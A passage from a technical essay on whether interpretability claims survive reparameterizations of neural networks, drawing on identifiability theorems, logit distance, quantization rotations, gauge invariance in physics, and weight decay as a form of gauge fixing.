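where the rows of L and L′ are the differences w(y) − w(y₀) and w′(y) − w′(y₀). If both matrices are invertible, then z′(x) = (L′)⁻¹·L·z(x), and the matrix (L′)⁻¹·L doesn't depend on the text.

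The diversity condition makes L and L′ invertible. It requires a vocabulary of at least d + 1 tokens whose vectors differ in d independent directions. Language models easily have enough tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000, while its final vector has 768 entries.

Suppose instead that d is 2 and there are only two tokens, with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 0). The probabilities then depend only on the first coordinate of z. A second model could keep that coordinate and replace the other with its cube, and in general no matrix would relate the two models' hidden vectors. A third token with the vector (0, 1) would rule this out, because its probability would depend on the second coordinate.

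The theorem allows the two models to compute their final vectors in completely different ways, so A can be any invertible matrix. For two RMSNorm transformers whose final vectors are varied enough, A must have the narrower form Γ′·R·Γ⁻¹ derived earlier. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers in either case, and networks with equal outputs may differ there as much as f and g do.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They reduced each layer's vectors to the directions in which they varied most, then used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear transformations that make two sets of vectors correlate most strongly. The average correlation is 1 if the sets are linear transformations of each other. The four models correlated much more strongly with each other at the last layer than at three earlier layers. This fits the theorem but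 doesn't test it directly, because the models differ in width and don't give equal outputs.

### Which linear properties equivalent models share

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops both the diversity condition and the requirement that the two models have the same d. It proves that two models give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their final vectors that affect the probabilities, with a matching map for the token vectors. The other parts of the final vectors can differ in any way. In the two-token example, the part that affects the probabilities is the first coordinate of z.

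Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties of one model must also hold in every equivalent model. One such property concerns questions about a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" In some models, the vector for the text followed by the question may be a linear function of the vector for the text alone, plus a constant, at least in the directions that determine the choice between "yes" and "no". A researcher can then read the answer from the text's vector with a linear probe. Marconato and colleagues prove that if one model has this property, and the property involves only the parts that affect the probabilities, then every equivalent model has it too. Each of those models therefore has a linear probe for the answer, though the probe's coefficients may differ between models.

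Equivalent models preserve parallel differences between token vectors less reliably. In some models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". In an equivalent model, these differences are guaranteed to be parallel only in the part of the space that affects the probabilities. If the diversity condition holds and both models have the same d, that part is the whole space, so the differences stay parallel, although right angles may still change.

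In practice, researchers often see parallel differences when they plot the directions in which a model's vectors vary most. Marconato and colleagues note that large differences in the irrelevant parts would have hidden this pattern. They suggest that the diversity condition may hold in these models, or that the architecture and training algorithm make some of the equivalent models more likely than others.

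### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee nearly linearly related hidden vectors when "nearly equal" means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence measures how much worse one model's probabilities predict outcomes drawn from the other's, and is zero only if the probabilities are equal.

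Their construction gives each label a vector of length ρ, each in a different direction. Each input's hidden vector points most nearly toward the vector of its own label. A second model assigns the same directions to the labels in a different order and moves the hidden vectors accordingly. If ρ is large, both models give almost all the probability to the same label for each input, so the new order affects only how they divide the remainder among the other labels.

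When Nielsen and colleagues increased ρ from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two models' hidden vectors never rose above 0.001.

They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with hidden vectors of two entries. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one training run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. This shows that two models can perform about equally well and still arrange their hidden vectors differently. It is weaker evidence than the construction, because the models' outputs were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1.

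Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, partly repair the theorem by using a different measure of closeness, the logit distance. They shift each model's scores, or logits, to average zero across the labels, then take the square root of the average squared distance between the two models' score vectors. They prove that if this distance is small enough, the mean canonical correlation must be close to 1. The guarantee is weaker if the scores vary little in one of the d directions available to them.

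Unlikely tokens explain much of the difference between the two measures. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the difference adds only about 0.000006 to the KL divergence, but it shifts the token's score relative to the others by about 6.9.

If every probability in both models is at least τ, and τ is less than 1/3, the KL divergence does limit the logit distance:

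(logit distance)² ≤ (4·(log τ)²/τ)·KL.

In practice, this limit is very loose. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00002, which makes the factor in front of the KL divergence at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.0001 then guarantees only that the squared logit distance is below about 2,300.

This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, usually by minimizing the KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues instead trained some students to minimize logit distance. In experiments on synthetic data and images, these students' hidden vectors were closer to a linear transformation of the teacher's than those of students trained with KL divergence. They also preserved more of the concepts that linear probes could find in the teacher. The guarantee covers only the final hidden vector, and ordinary training does not directly minimize logit distance.

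### When only identical weights will do

Two members of an orbit give the same outputs as long as nothing acts on their weights or activations. Further training is enough to separate them. In gradient descent, each weight changes by a small step size η times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, in the direction that reduces the loss. Let s be the slope of the loss with respect to the output. For f = a·b·x, the slope is s·b·x for the weight a and s·a·x for the weight b. After one step, the product of the weights is

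(a − η·s·b·x)·(b − η·s·a·x) = a·b − η·s·x·(a² + b²) + η²·s²·x²·a·b.

If η is small, the last term is negligible, so the product changes in proportion to a² + b². That sum is 2 for (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1).

Suppose the input is 1, the desired output is 2, and the loss is half the squared error. Both networks output 1, so s is −1. After one step with a step size of 0.01, (1, 1) becomes (1.01, 1.01), and the output rises only to about 1.02. The other setting becomes (10.001, 0.2), and its output rises to about 2.0, the desired value. With a step size of 0.05, the first network reaches only about 1.1, and the second overshoots to about 6.0.

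The setting (−1, −1) behaves just like (1, 1), because a² + b² is 2 in both cases. More generally, if a reparameterization only rotates or reflects a hidden layer, doing it before a step of plain gradient descent gives the same network as doing it afterward. Nielsen and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that Kornblith and colleagues used this fact to argue that measures of similarity between hidden vectors should be invariant only under orthogonal transformations.

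Even these settings are not interchangeable under every operation. For example, researchers sometimes combine two models by averaging their weights. The average of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input, although the two networks compute the same function.

Rotations also matter when engineers round a model's numbers to save memory. A common method rounds each entry of a vector to one of a few evenly spaced levels. The largest entry determines the spacing, so one very large entry makes the rounding coarse for all the others. QuaRot and SpinQuant, two 2024 methods for compressing language models, rotate the vectors before rounding to spread the size of such an entry across many entries. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model with its gains absorbed, such a rotation does not change the model's output until the numbers are rounded.

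A vector with four entries can show the effect. Let h = (12, 1, 1, −1), and let the next layer multiply it by the row w = (1, 4, 4, −4), so the exact output is 24. Suppose that only seven levels are available, the integers from −3 to 3 multiplied by a third of the largest entry. Let R be the orthogonal matrix with rows (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½).

| | Original | Rotated by R |
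|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector | (12, 1, 1, −1) | (6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 4.5) |
| Row of the next layer | (1, 4, 4, −4) | (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, −5.5) |
| Output before rounding | 24 | 24 |
| Hidden vector after rounding | (12, 0, 0, 0) | (6.5, 6.5, 6.5, 4.33) |
| Output after rounding | 12 | 24.9 |

Rounding halves the original network's output but changes the rotated network's output by only about 4 percent. QuaRot uses rotations whose entries, like those of R, all have the same magnitude, and it chooses their signs partly at random. SpinQuant instead trains the rotation to make the rounded model more accurate, which would be pointless if every member of the orbit behaved the same after rounding.

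## The purist argument and its model in physics

Purists model their requirement on physicists' rule that a number does not represent anything physical if it changes when only the description changes. Electromagnetism is the standard example, and it also shows how applying the rule too quickly can mislead.

### Potentials and fields

Physicists assign an electric potential, in volts, to every point in space. They can assign the two terminals of a 1.5-volt battery potentials of 0 and 1.5, or 100 and 101.5. The predicted current through any circuit is the same either way, because it depends only on the difference between the potentials.

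Magnetism has more freedom of this kind. The vector potential A assigns an arrow to every point, and the magnetic field is the curl of A, which measures how the arrows circulate around a point. In a plane, the curl is the rate at which A's second component changes with x, minus the rate at which its first component changes with y. Suppose the field has strength 2 everywhere. The potentials A = (−2y, 0) and A = (0, 2x) both give this field, even though at the point (1, 3) the first is (−6, 0) and the second is (0, 2).

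The second potential equals the first plus (2y, 2x), the gradient of the function λ = 2xy (its slopes in x and y). A physicist can add the gradient of any smooth function λ to A without changing the magnetic field, because a gradient has no curl. If λ varies with time, the physicist must also subtract its rate of change from the electric potential to keep the electric field unchanged. Physicists call this a gauge transformation. The potentials can change while the fields stay the same, just as the weights a and b of the one-neuron network can change while their product a·b stays the same.

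In *Why Gauge?*, Rovelli (2013) traces the case against potentials to the physicist Paul Dirac. Because λ can be any function of time, the equations do not determine future potentials from present ones. Two solutions can start with the same potentials and later differ in them, even though their fields agree at all times. If the laws of classical physics are deterministic, only the quantities on which such solutions agree can be physical.

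### The Aharonov–Bohm effect

Quantum mechanics makes it harder to maintain the natural view that the electric and magnetic fields are real and the potentials are a device for calculating them. Suppose a beam of electrons splits, passes on both sides of a long, thin coil, and meets again at a screen, where it forms bright and dark fringes. A current in the coil creates a magnetic field inside it but, in the ideal case, none outside, and the electrons never enter the coil. Yet switching on the current shifts the fringes.

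Werner Ehrenberg and Raymond Siday predicted this effect in 1949, and Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm published their own analysis in 1959. In 1986 Akira Tonomura and his collaborators observed it with a superconducting film that kept the magnetic field away from the electrons' paths.

The calculation uses the vector potential A, which is not zero outside the coil. Each path gives the electron a phase, a position in a repeating cycle, that depends on the sum of A along the path. Because the paths share both endpoints, a gauge transformation adds the same number to both sums, the change in λ from start to end. If the sums are 7 and 3 and λ rises by 10, they become 17 and 13, but the difference is still 4. This difference equals the sum of A around the closed loop, which is the magnetic flux Φ through the coil. The phase difference is qΦ/ħ, where q is the electron's charge and ħ is Planck's constant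 divided by 2π.

The prediction is therefore invariant, although the potential is not. The fields along the electrons' paths are all zero, so they are not enough to derive the prediction. The sum around the loop contains slightly more information than is needed to predict the fringes. Phases that differ by a full cycle are equivalent, so two fluxes that differ by 2πħ/q produce identical fringes.

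Physicists still disagree about what the Aharonov–Bohm effect shows. Lev Vaidman has argued that a fully quantum treatment of the coil explains it without potentials. But both sides predict the same interference fringes. They disagree about which invariant quantities to regard as fundamental and whether those quantities act locally.

A purist therefore needs a complete list of invariants before dismissing a claim. In an attention head without rotary encoding, reparameterizations can turn the query matrix W_Q into any matrix that ignores the same directions in the residual stream, and the same is true of the key matrix W_K. Someone who examined the two matrices separately would find little that is invariant except those ignored directions, and would miss the product W_Qᵀ·W_K, which is also invariant and determines every attention score.

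### Temperature scales

A similar rule applies to everyday measurements. The statement "20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C" is about Celsius numbers rather than heat, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. In measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent qualities, the general rule is that a statement is meaningful only if every permissible change of scale preserves its truth.

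For Celsius and Fahrenheit, the permissible changes of scale multiply each temperature by a positive number and add a constant. These changes preserve ratios of differences. The rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the rise from 10 °C to 15 °C, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, where the two rises are 18 and 9 degrees.

The permissible changes of scale depend on what is known about the quantity. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, so the only permissible change is multiplication by a constant. In kelvins the two temperatures are 293.15 and 283.15, and the statement that the first is about 3.5 percent higher is meaningful. Discovering a natural zero made such ratios meaningful by ruling out scales that start elsewhere. Pragmatists think a network's architecture and training can similarly limit which reparameterizations are permissible, making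 more claims about the network meaningful.

In a footnote, Rovelli distinguishes choosing a unit from gauge invariance, although he notes that the idea of gauge began with Hermann Weyl's work on the relativity of scale. In both cases, though, one must specify the permissible changes and then check which statements still hold under them.

### The argument by premises

Applied to neural networks, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

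1. An interpretability claim is about the model.
2. Networks related by a reparameterization are the same model.
3. Therefore, a claim that is true of one such network and false of another is not about the model.

The reasoning is valid, because one thing cannot both have and lack the same property. But the conclusion is weaker than the purist position that such claims are meaningless. "The Celsius number for this room is twice the number for that one" can be true even though it isn't about heat alone. Similarly, "the hidden activation is 3" is true of the one-neuron network with weights (1, 1) when the input is 3, though it isn't true of every network in the orbit.

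Karasan draws this weaker conclusion and uses it as a test of measurement validity. Let X contain a model's activations for a passage of text, with one row per token, and let A contain its activations for a proposed answer. A statistic T passes if T(XR, AR) = T(X, A) for every rotation or reflection R that the architecture allows. Karasan treats the reparameterization as a controlled experiment in which the input and output stay fixed, so any change in T must come from the choice of hidden coordinates.

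A statistic must pass this test to describe the input-output function, but passing isn't sufficient. A statistic that always returns 7 would pass, and so would the earlier claim that some hidden unit is active whenever x₁ is positive. That claim holds throughout the orbit of the ReLU network f but not for its equivalent g.

In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) applies the argument to gradients, the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights. Engineers often use the size of a gradient to estimate how important a part of a network is, for example when deciding which attention heads to remove. Multiplying a head's query weights by 10 and dividing its key weights by 10 changes no output, but it divides the query gradient by 10 and multiplies the key gradient by 10. If both gradients start with length 1, the sum of their squared lengths rises from 2 to 100.01.

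Kim proves that such rescalings can put a model's heads in any order of importance. Each head can have its own scaling, which can make that head's score as large as desired if both of the head's gradients are nonzero. One can therefore leave the head that should rank last unchanged, raise the score of the next one above that head's score, and continue up the list.

The rankings also changed in practice. In 66 tests on language classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads before and after a rescaling was one head. Kim also rewrote a sentiment classifier for film reviews without changing its predictions, then removed 22 heads from each version according to their gradients. The two sets of removed heads differed in four places, and the resulting models had accuracies of 50.92 and 94.84 percent.

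Kim concludes that these scores are not properties of the learned function. The proof supports that conclusion, but it is less clear how much error the scores introduce in unmodified models. In the eight public models Kim examined, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 balanced the query and key weights, so the original weights were already fairly close to balanced.

### What a claim has to specify

Yao and colleagues turn the argument into a requirement that researchers specify four things when they make a claim about representations: the group G of changes that count as mere redescription, the space M that contains the object under study, the procedure F that produces the object, and the predicate P that they assert of it. Specifying M includes stating how its objects change under G.

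Suppose a researcher averages a model's activations separately over prompts it refuses and prompts it answers, and gets (5, 2) and (3, 1). The procedure F subtracts the second average from the first, which gives the object (2, 1). The predicate P might be "has length less than 3".

The conditions on F and P are

F(g·φ) = g·F(φ) and P(g·m) = P(m),

where φ is the representation, m is any object in M, and g is any change in G. The first condition requires that transforming the activations and then applying the procedure gives the same result as applying the procedure first and then transforming the object. Subtraction meets it. The matrix D with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns the averages into (7, 2) and (4, 1), whose difference is (3, 1), and D also turns (2, 1) into (3, 1).

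A procedure that returns the coordinate axis with the largest difference would fail under rotation, because it can only return an axis and a 45-degree rotation moves an axis to a diagonal.

The second condition concerns what the researcher says about the result. The vector (2, 1) has a length of about 2.24 and (3, 1) a length of about 3.16, so "is shorter than 3" fails if G contains D. It passes if G contains only rotations and reflections. If the researcher computes a second difference from prompts in French, "the English and French differences are parallel" passes for every invertible matrix.

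Yao and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could meet both conditions by choosing a very small group or asserting very little. They therefore measure the strength of a claim by the largest group under which it still holds. They also require G to include at least every reparameterization that the architecture allows at the reading point.

One objection to the scheme is that it makes some conclusions narrower and some comparisons harder. Purists accept this. A researcher could avoid these drawbacks by allowing only changes that preserve distances, but some architectures also allow other changes, such as stretching a head's query and key coordinates.

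The other objection is that the scheme only gives new names to assumptions researchers already make. One example is a line of work that chooses an inner product under which unrelated concepts are at right angles. Critics have replied that near-right angles can arise in high-dimensional spaces for other reasons. Yao and colleagues answer that stating the inner product explicitly gives the two sides a precise question to argue about, namely which inner product the evidence supports.

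### Claims about one trained model

One objection to the premise that an interpretability claim is about the model is that a researcher may want to describe only the particular weights that training produced. For example, they can check whether a vector in a weight file has length 3 without rewriting the network.

This is also how researchers usually work when they steer a model by adding a vector to its activations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that steering a frozen model can't reparameterize it, because that would require changing the next layer's weights. The paper also shows that steering has the same effect in the rewritten network if the added vector is rewritten in the same way. For example, with a hidden vector h = (5, 2) and a next-layer row (2, 3), adding (0, 1) to h raises the output from 16 to 19. In the rewritten network,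 where h is (7, 2) and the row is (2, 1), adding D·(0, 1) = (1, 1) also raises it from 16 to 19.

Yao and colleagues agree that the geometry of a trained set of weights is a fact about those weights, but they say it belongs to the weights and the training procedure together, not to the function. In their view, a researcher must show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs before attributing it to anything more general. They think researchers rarely do this.

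The reply is correct for general claims, such as "transformers trained on English text keep these two concepts at a right angle". An angle of exactly 90 degrees in one file cannot establish such a claim. If the angle recurs in many independent runs, the training procedure or the architecture presumably causes it, and a purist would have to concede that the measurement revealed something real about that cause.

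But some claims don't need to be general. A company that monitors one deployed model with one probe wants to know whether the probe will keep working on that model. It can check this by testing the probe on new inputs, and by repeating the test whenever it fine-tunes or compresses the model. Retraining the model from a new seed would not answer the question.

Stability across runs can also be hard to define for a claim tied to particular coordinates. The order of ReLU units is arbitrary, so "unit 7 detects dogs" would rarely hold in a second run, even if training always produced a dog detector somewhere. The researcher has to replace it with "some unit detects dogs", which is already invariant under reordering.

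### Two weight files and one physical state

The premise that reparameterized networks are the same model relies more directly on the comparison with physics, where potentials related by a gauge transformation describe the same physical state. Nobody can apply the transformation in a laboratory, because it changes nothing physical. Reparameterizing a network, by contrast, produces a second file with different parameter values, which anyone can compare with the first.

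Dirac's argument from determinism doesn't apply to networks either. Electromagnetic theory leaves the future potentials undetermined, but a network's weights and input determine every hidden activation, so treating those activations as real doesn't conflict with the laws of the system.

Engineers reparameterize networks in other ways besides rotating vectors before rounding. Kim lists compression methods that rescale neighbouring layers before making any change that affects the output. If an engineer then ranks attention heads by their gradients, the ranking will depend partly on that rescaling. This supports the purist's practical warning, but it also shows that the original and rescaled networks are different objects.

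Those objects behave differently under further training and rounding, so they count as the same only for certain purposes. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) formalizes this idea for causal models. It defines the gauge group as the set of changes that preserve a chosen list of observable quantities, so adding to the list can shrink the group.

In the one-neuron network, if only the output is observable, any nonzero rescaling g is allowed. If the output after one step of gradient descent is also observable, the sum a² + b² matters too. Only g = 1 and g = −1 preserve both a·b and a² + b² for every pair of weights. A purist can accept this result and still require invariance, but only relative to a stated list of observations.

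*Anomalies in Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) similarly treats joint rotations of queries and keys as redundant when analysing networks through the statistics of their outputs. It adds that the symmetry still matters because its content lies in the geometry of the parameter space.

The purist also has to say which networks can be compared. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) studies how attention brings information into a form a language model can express in words. It describes a network whose residual stream has a different scale after each layer. This network computes the same function as the original, but an ordinary transformer has no weight that could rescale the residual vector carried past a layer. The paper acknowledges that the rewritten network has a different architecture, but maintains that its argument requires only that the two networks compute the same function.

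Which claims count as invariant depends on which reparameterizations are allowed. In an RMSNorm transformer, the claim that the residual stream's length doubles between layers 5 and 10 stays true if the whole stream is rotated or rescaled by a common factor, but it can become false if each layer is given its own scale.

### Rovelli on coupled systems

Rovelli questions whether gauge-dependent quantities are redundant even in physics. In the standard equations, an electron field interacts with the vector potential A, not directly with the magnetic field. A gauge transformation changes both the electron field and A, but leaves the interaction as a whole unchanged. Rovelli calls gauge-dependent quantities "handles" through which systems couple.

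He illustrates this with two fleets of spaceships in otherwise empty space. Suppose the first fleet has three ships at positions 0, 2 and 5 along a line. Their crews can measure the gaps between neighboring ships, 2 and 3, but adding 100 to all three positions would change nothing they can measure. The second fleet has two ships at positions 10 and 14, with a gap of 4. When the fleets meet, the crews can also measure the gap between the ship at 5 and the ship at 10. This gap can't be worked out from the gaps within each fleet. It depends on a position in the first fleet and a position in the second, both of which were arbitrary while the fleets were apart.

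Fleets of N and M ships have N − 1 and M − 1 internal gaps, while the combined fleet has N + M − 1, one more than the two fleets have separately. Once the fleets are combined, shifting just one of them is a real change. Everything stays the same only if both shift by the same amount.

Rovelli's *Gauge is more than mathematical redundancy* (2020) gives a more realistic example. A black hole alone in the universe has no position or velocity, because solutions that differ only in these are related by a gauge transformation, but an actual black hole has both relative to its galaxy. *The relational ontology of contemporary physics* (2022) makes the same argument and concludes that a gauge transformation is a redundancy only for an isolated system.

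Attention heads contain a close parallel. The coordinates of queries and keys are arbitrary when either is considered alone, but the score qᵀk is not. A linear probe is an example of coupling to something outside the network. Its output changes if someone reparameterizes the network alone, but not if they also transform the probe to match. The output is therefore an invariant of the network and the probe together, even though the probe's coefficients are not an invariant of the network.

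Averaging the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) gives (0, 0), which loses the function that both networks compute, but averaging (−1, −1) with itself preserves it. Like the gap between the fleets, the relative sign of the two networks matters only when someone combines them.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reach a similar view from causal inference. They ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions relevant to it, and the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that the available interactions cannot distinguish. In their example, two iron filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet shows that only one is magnetized.

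This gives pragmatists a partial defence. Rovelli says that restricting attention to invariants isn't wrong, because one can always enlarge the system to include whatever couples to it. He also holds that measuring a gauge-dependent quantity requires a reference outside the system, so a pragmatist who reports the angle between two keys should be able to say what supplies that reference. The network never takes the dot product of two keys, so the attention computation can't supply it. The training algorithm or a rounding procedure might, but the pragmatist would then need to show that the angle matters there.

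### Wentworth's argument about coordinate freedom

In the essay *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, John Wentworth asks what would remain of interpretability if its tools could not depend on coordinates. He allows any smooth, reversible change of coordinates at each layer. Layer i has the activation vector xᵢ, and the function fᵢ computes the next layer from it. If gᵢ(xᵢ) replaces xᵢ, the preceding function becomes gᵢ∘fᵢ₋₁, which applies gᵢ last, and the next becomes fᵢ∘gᵢ⁻¹, which first undoes gᵢ. The map gᵢ can bend the space as well as rotate and stretch it. For example, it could replace ordinary coordinates with a radius and angles, wherever those are smooth.

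Near any given input, a smooth function is approximately linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes that linear approximation. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one input. Changing the coordinates on both sides of a layer multiplies its Jacobian on the left and right by invertible matrices, and Wentworth's rule allows any choice of these matrices. For example, if the Jacobian has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), subtracting twice the first row from the second gives rows (1, 2) and (0, 0). Subtracting twice the first column from the second then gives rows (1, 0) and (0, 0).

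The same procedure can turn any Jacobian into a matrix with some number of ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The number of ones is the rank, so two Jacobians of the same shape and rank are equivalent. The rank is therefore the only invariant local property of a layer.

The rank can still be informative. A layer might map 512 inputs to 512 outputs but depend on only 22 combinations of the inputs. Wentworth suggests looking for such a summary by computing the Jacobian at many inputs and checking whether its rank is consistently low. Trained networks, however, are likely to have a rank that is only approximately low, and approximate rank is not invariant under reparameterization. For example, a diagonal Jacobian with entries 1 and 0.001 is close to rank one, but multiplying the second output by 1,000 turns it into the identity.

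Wentworth first considers functions on the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} to find what stays invariant beyond the neighbourhood of one input. Suppose one function sends three inputs to one output and two to another, while a second function splits them four and one. Relabelling the inputs and outputs preserves only the sizes of the groups of inputs that share an output, so it can't turn the first function into the second.

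For continuous activations, a change of coordinates preserves only topology, the properties of a shape that survive smooth, reversible deformation. It doesn't preserve size, since a smooth map can stretch a short interval into an infinite line. The set of inputs that a layer sends to a given output may be a circle, a line or several separate pieces, and no change of coordinates can turn one into another.

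Wentworth guesses that low-dimensional summaries would account for a bit less than half of interpretability, and topology for a small additional part. The main property lost is sparsity, meaning that each output depends on only a few inputs. With complete freedom to choose coordinates, we can always find some in which the layers are sparse, so we learn nothing about the network by finding sparsity.

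The list for a single layer leaves out some relations between layers. Suppose two successive layers have Jacobians of rank one. Their product has rank zero if the second Jacobian maps the first's output direction to zero, and rank one otherwise. Changing the coordinates between the layers doesn't affect the product, so its rank is an invariant that the ranks of the individual layers don't determine. The Aharonov–Bohm effect likewise involves an invariant of the whole that can't be found by examining the parts separately. Wentworth allows that one can build some further structure from the summaries between layers, but he doesn't expect it to recover most of what is missing.

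In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose an alignment map, a reversible change of coordinates for the hidden activations, and match some of the new coordinates to the algorithm's intermediate values. They then replace the values of those coordinates with the values from a different input and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

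Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm by some alignment map if the maps can be arbitrarily complex. They also tried the method on language models with random weights, using a task the models cannot do, which was to complete sentences with the name of the person who receives something. With nonlinear alignment maps, the models still passed 100 percent of the method's tests. The general proof does not apply if the maps are restricted to linear ones.

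Wentworth's result is that almost no claims hold in every coordinate system. Sutter and colleagues show that if a claim needs to hold in only one coordinate system, and there is enough freedom in choosing it, every such claim is true. In both cases the permitted changes are so broad that the claims no longer distinguish one network from another.

### Whether the group was too large

Wentworth concludes that the permitted changes of coordinates must be restricted, and suggests that the data, the random initial weights or the training algorithm could supply a restriction. His result therefore counts against requiring invariance under every smooth change of coordinates, but it doesn't refute the purist position as defined here, which requires invariance only under the reparameterizations that an architecture allows.

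Those groups are much smaller, and they preserve some kinds of sparsity. The changes allowed for ReLU units never turn a zero activation into a nonzero one, so the number of inactive units for a given input is invariant. The number of zero weights is also invariant in a plain ReLU network. In a transformer, rotating the residual stream can make zero weights nonzero in the matrices that read from it, but it doesn't affect which ReLU units are active.

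The purist still needs a reason to stop at these groups. If two networks are the same model because they compute the same function, it shouldn't matter whether they have the same architecture. Networks f and g should also count as the same model, and so should the transformer with a different scale at each layer. Applied consistently, this reasoning leads to the equal-function standard, which rules out claims about a network's internals.

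If the architecture matters, equal outputs are not enough to make two networks the same model. The purist can reply that a claim about units or heads already presupposes the architecture, just as a claim about temperature differences presupposes that equal intervals are meaningful. This is a reasonable position, but the purist who takes it concedes that how a network is built can determine which descriptions are natural. A pragmatist can then ask why the placement of a ReLU should count as a relevant fact when the algorithm that trained the weights does not.

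## The pragmatist argument: what architecture and training fix

A pragmatist counts the training algorithm, as well as the architecture, among the facts that can make one description of a network better than another. The argument goes as follows:

1. At a given reading point, the architecture allows only a limited group of reparameterizations.
2. Initialization, weight decay and the optimizer make training end at some members of an orbit much more often than at others.
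3. This preference is regular enough for researchers to rely on when they measure.
4. Therefore, measurements made in the description that training produces are informative about the network.

The first premise is stronger at some reading points than at others. It is strong for ReLU units, which allow only reordering and positive rescaling, and weak for the values of an attention head, which allow any map in GL(d_head). Where the architecture leaves a lot of freedom, the argument depends on the other two premises, which are about what training does.

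Pragmatists call the preferred description natural, which can mean either that training reliably reaches it or that it helps explain the computation. If training always ended with |a| = |b| in the one-neuron network, that regularity wouldn't help explain what the network computes, because every function a·b·x has a description with |a| = |b|. Conversely, some rotation might put each of a model's concepts on its own axis, which would make the model much easier to explain, even if no training run found that rotation. The second and third premises concern only what training reaches.

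### Weight decay in the one-neuron network

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as adding λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ is the decay strength. In the one-neuron network that sum is

a² + b² = (|a| − |b|)² + 2·|a·b|.

The last term is the same for every member of an orbit, so the sum is smallest when |a| = |b|. If the product is 1, the sum is smallest only at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are related by O(1).

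Without decay, initialization determines where on the orbit training ends up. If the steps are very small, a changes at the rate −s·x·b and b at the rate −s·x·a, where s is again the slope of the loss with respect to the output. Both a² and b² then change at the rate −2·s·x·a·b, so a² − b² stays constant. A network that starts at (10, 0.1) keeps a difference of 99.99 throughout training.

Weight decay adds −λ·a and −λ·b to the rates at which a and b change. The difference a² − b² then changes at the rate −2λ·(a² − b²), so it shrinks exponentially whatever the loss is. With a step size of 0.0003 and a decay strength of 0.1, it would halve about every 11,600 steps.

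The same reasoning applies to a ReLU unit, with the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors in place of |b| and |a|. If these lengths are 8 and 2, halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones makes both lengths 4 and reduces the total squared weight from 68 to 32. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, shows that every orbit has such a balanced member if no length is zero.

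Terin also trained ReLU networks with 20 hidden units to fit a noisy curve, adding a penalty on the imbalance alone. With a step size of 0.02, training was unstable without the penalty and stable with it. A weak penalty gave a validation error of 0.5156, compared with 0.5169 without one, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. In this small experiment, position on the orbit affected how stable training was but had little effect on how well the finished network performed.

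### Weight decay for queries and keys

Consider an attention head without rotary encoding, and suppose that W_Q and W_K both have rank d_head. A reparameterization M replaces W_Q with M·W_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀ·W_K. The total squared weight becomes

tr(N·W_Q·W_Qᵀ) + tr(N⁻¹·W_K·W_Kᵀ), where N = MᵀM

and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. As a function of N, this total is strictly convex (shaped like a bowl), so exactly one N minimizes it. Two matrices M with the same N differ only by a rotation or reflection. Minimizing the total squared weight therefore reduces the freedom from GL(d_head) to O(d_head). For a head of width 64, that is 2,016 free numbers instead of 4,096.

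At the minimum, W_Q·W_Qᵀ = W_K·W_Kᵀ. This means that corresponding rows of W_Q and W_K have the same length, and corresponding pairs of rows have the same dot product. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that this condition holds wherever the sum of the loss and the squared-weight penalty has zero slope, and that any initial imbalance decays exponentially if the steps are very small, as it does in the one-neuron network. The same results apply to W_V and W_O.

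For example, let W_Q and W_K both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which gives a total squared weight of 4. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have keys at a right angle. If M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the attention scores stay the same, but the keys become (1, −1) and (0, 1), which are 135 degrees apart. The total squared weight rises to 6, so weight decay favours the version with the right angle.

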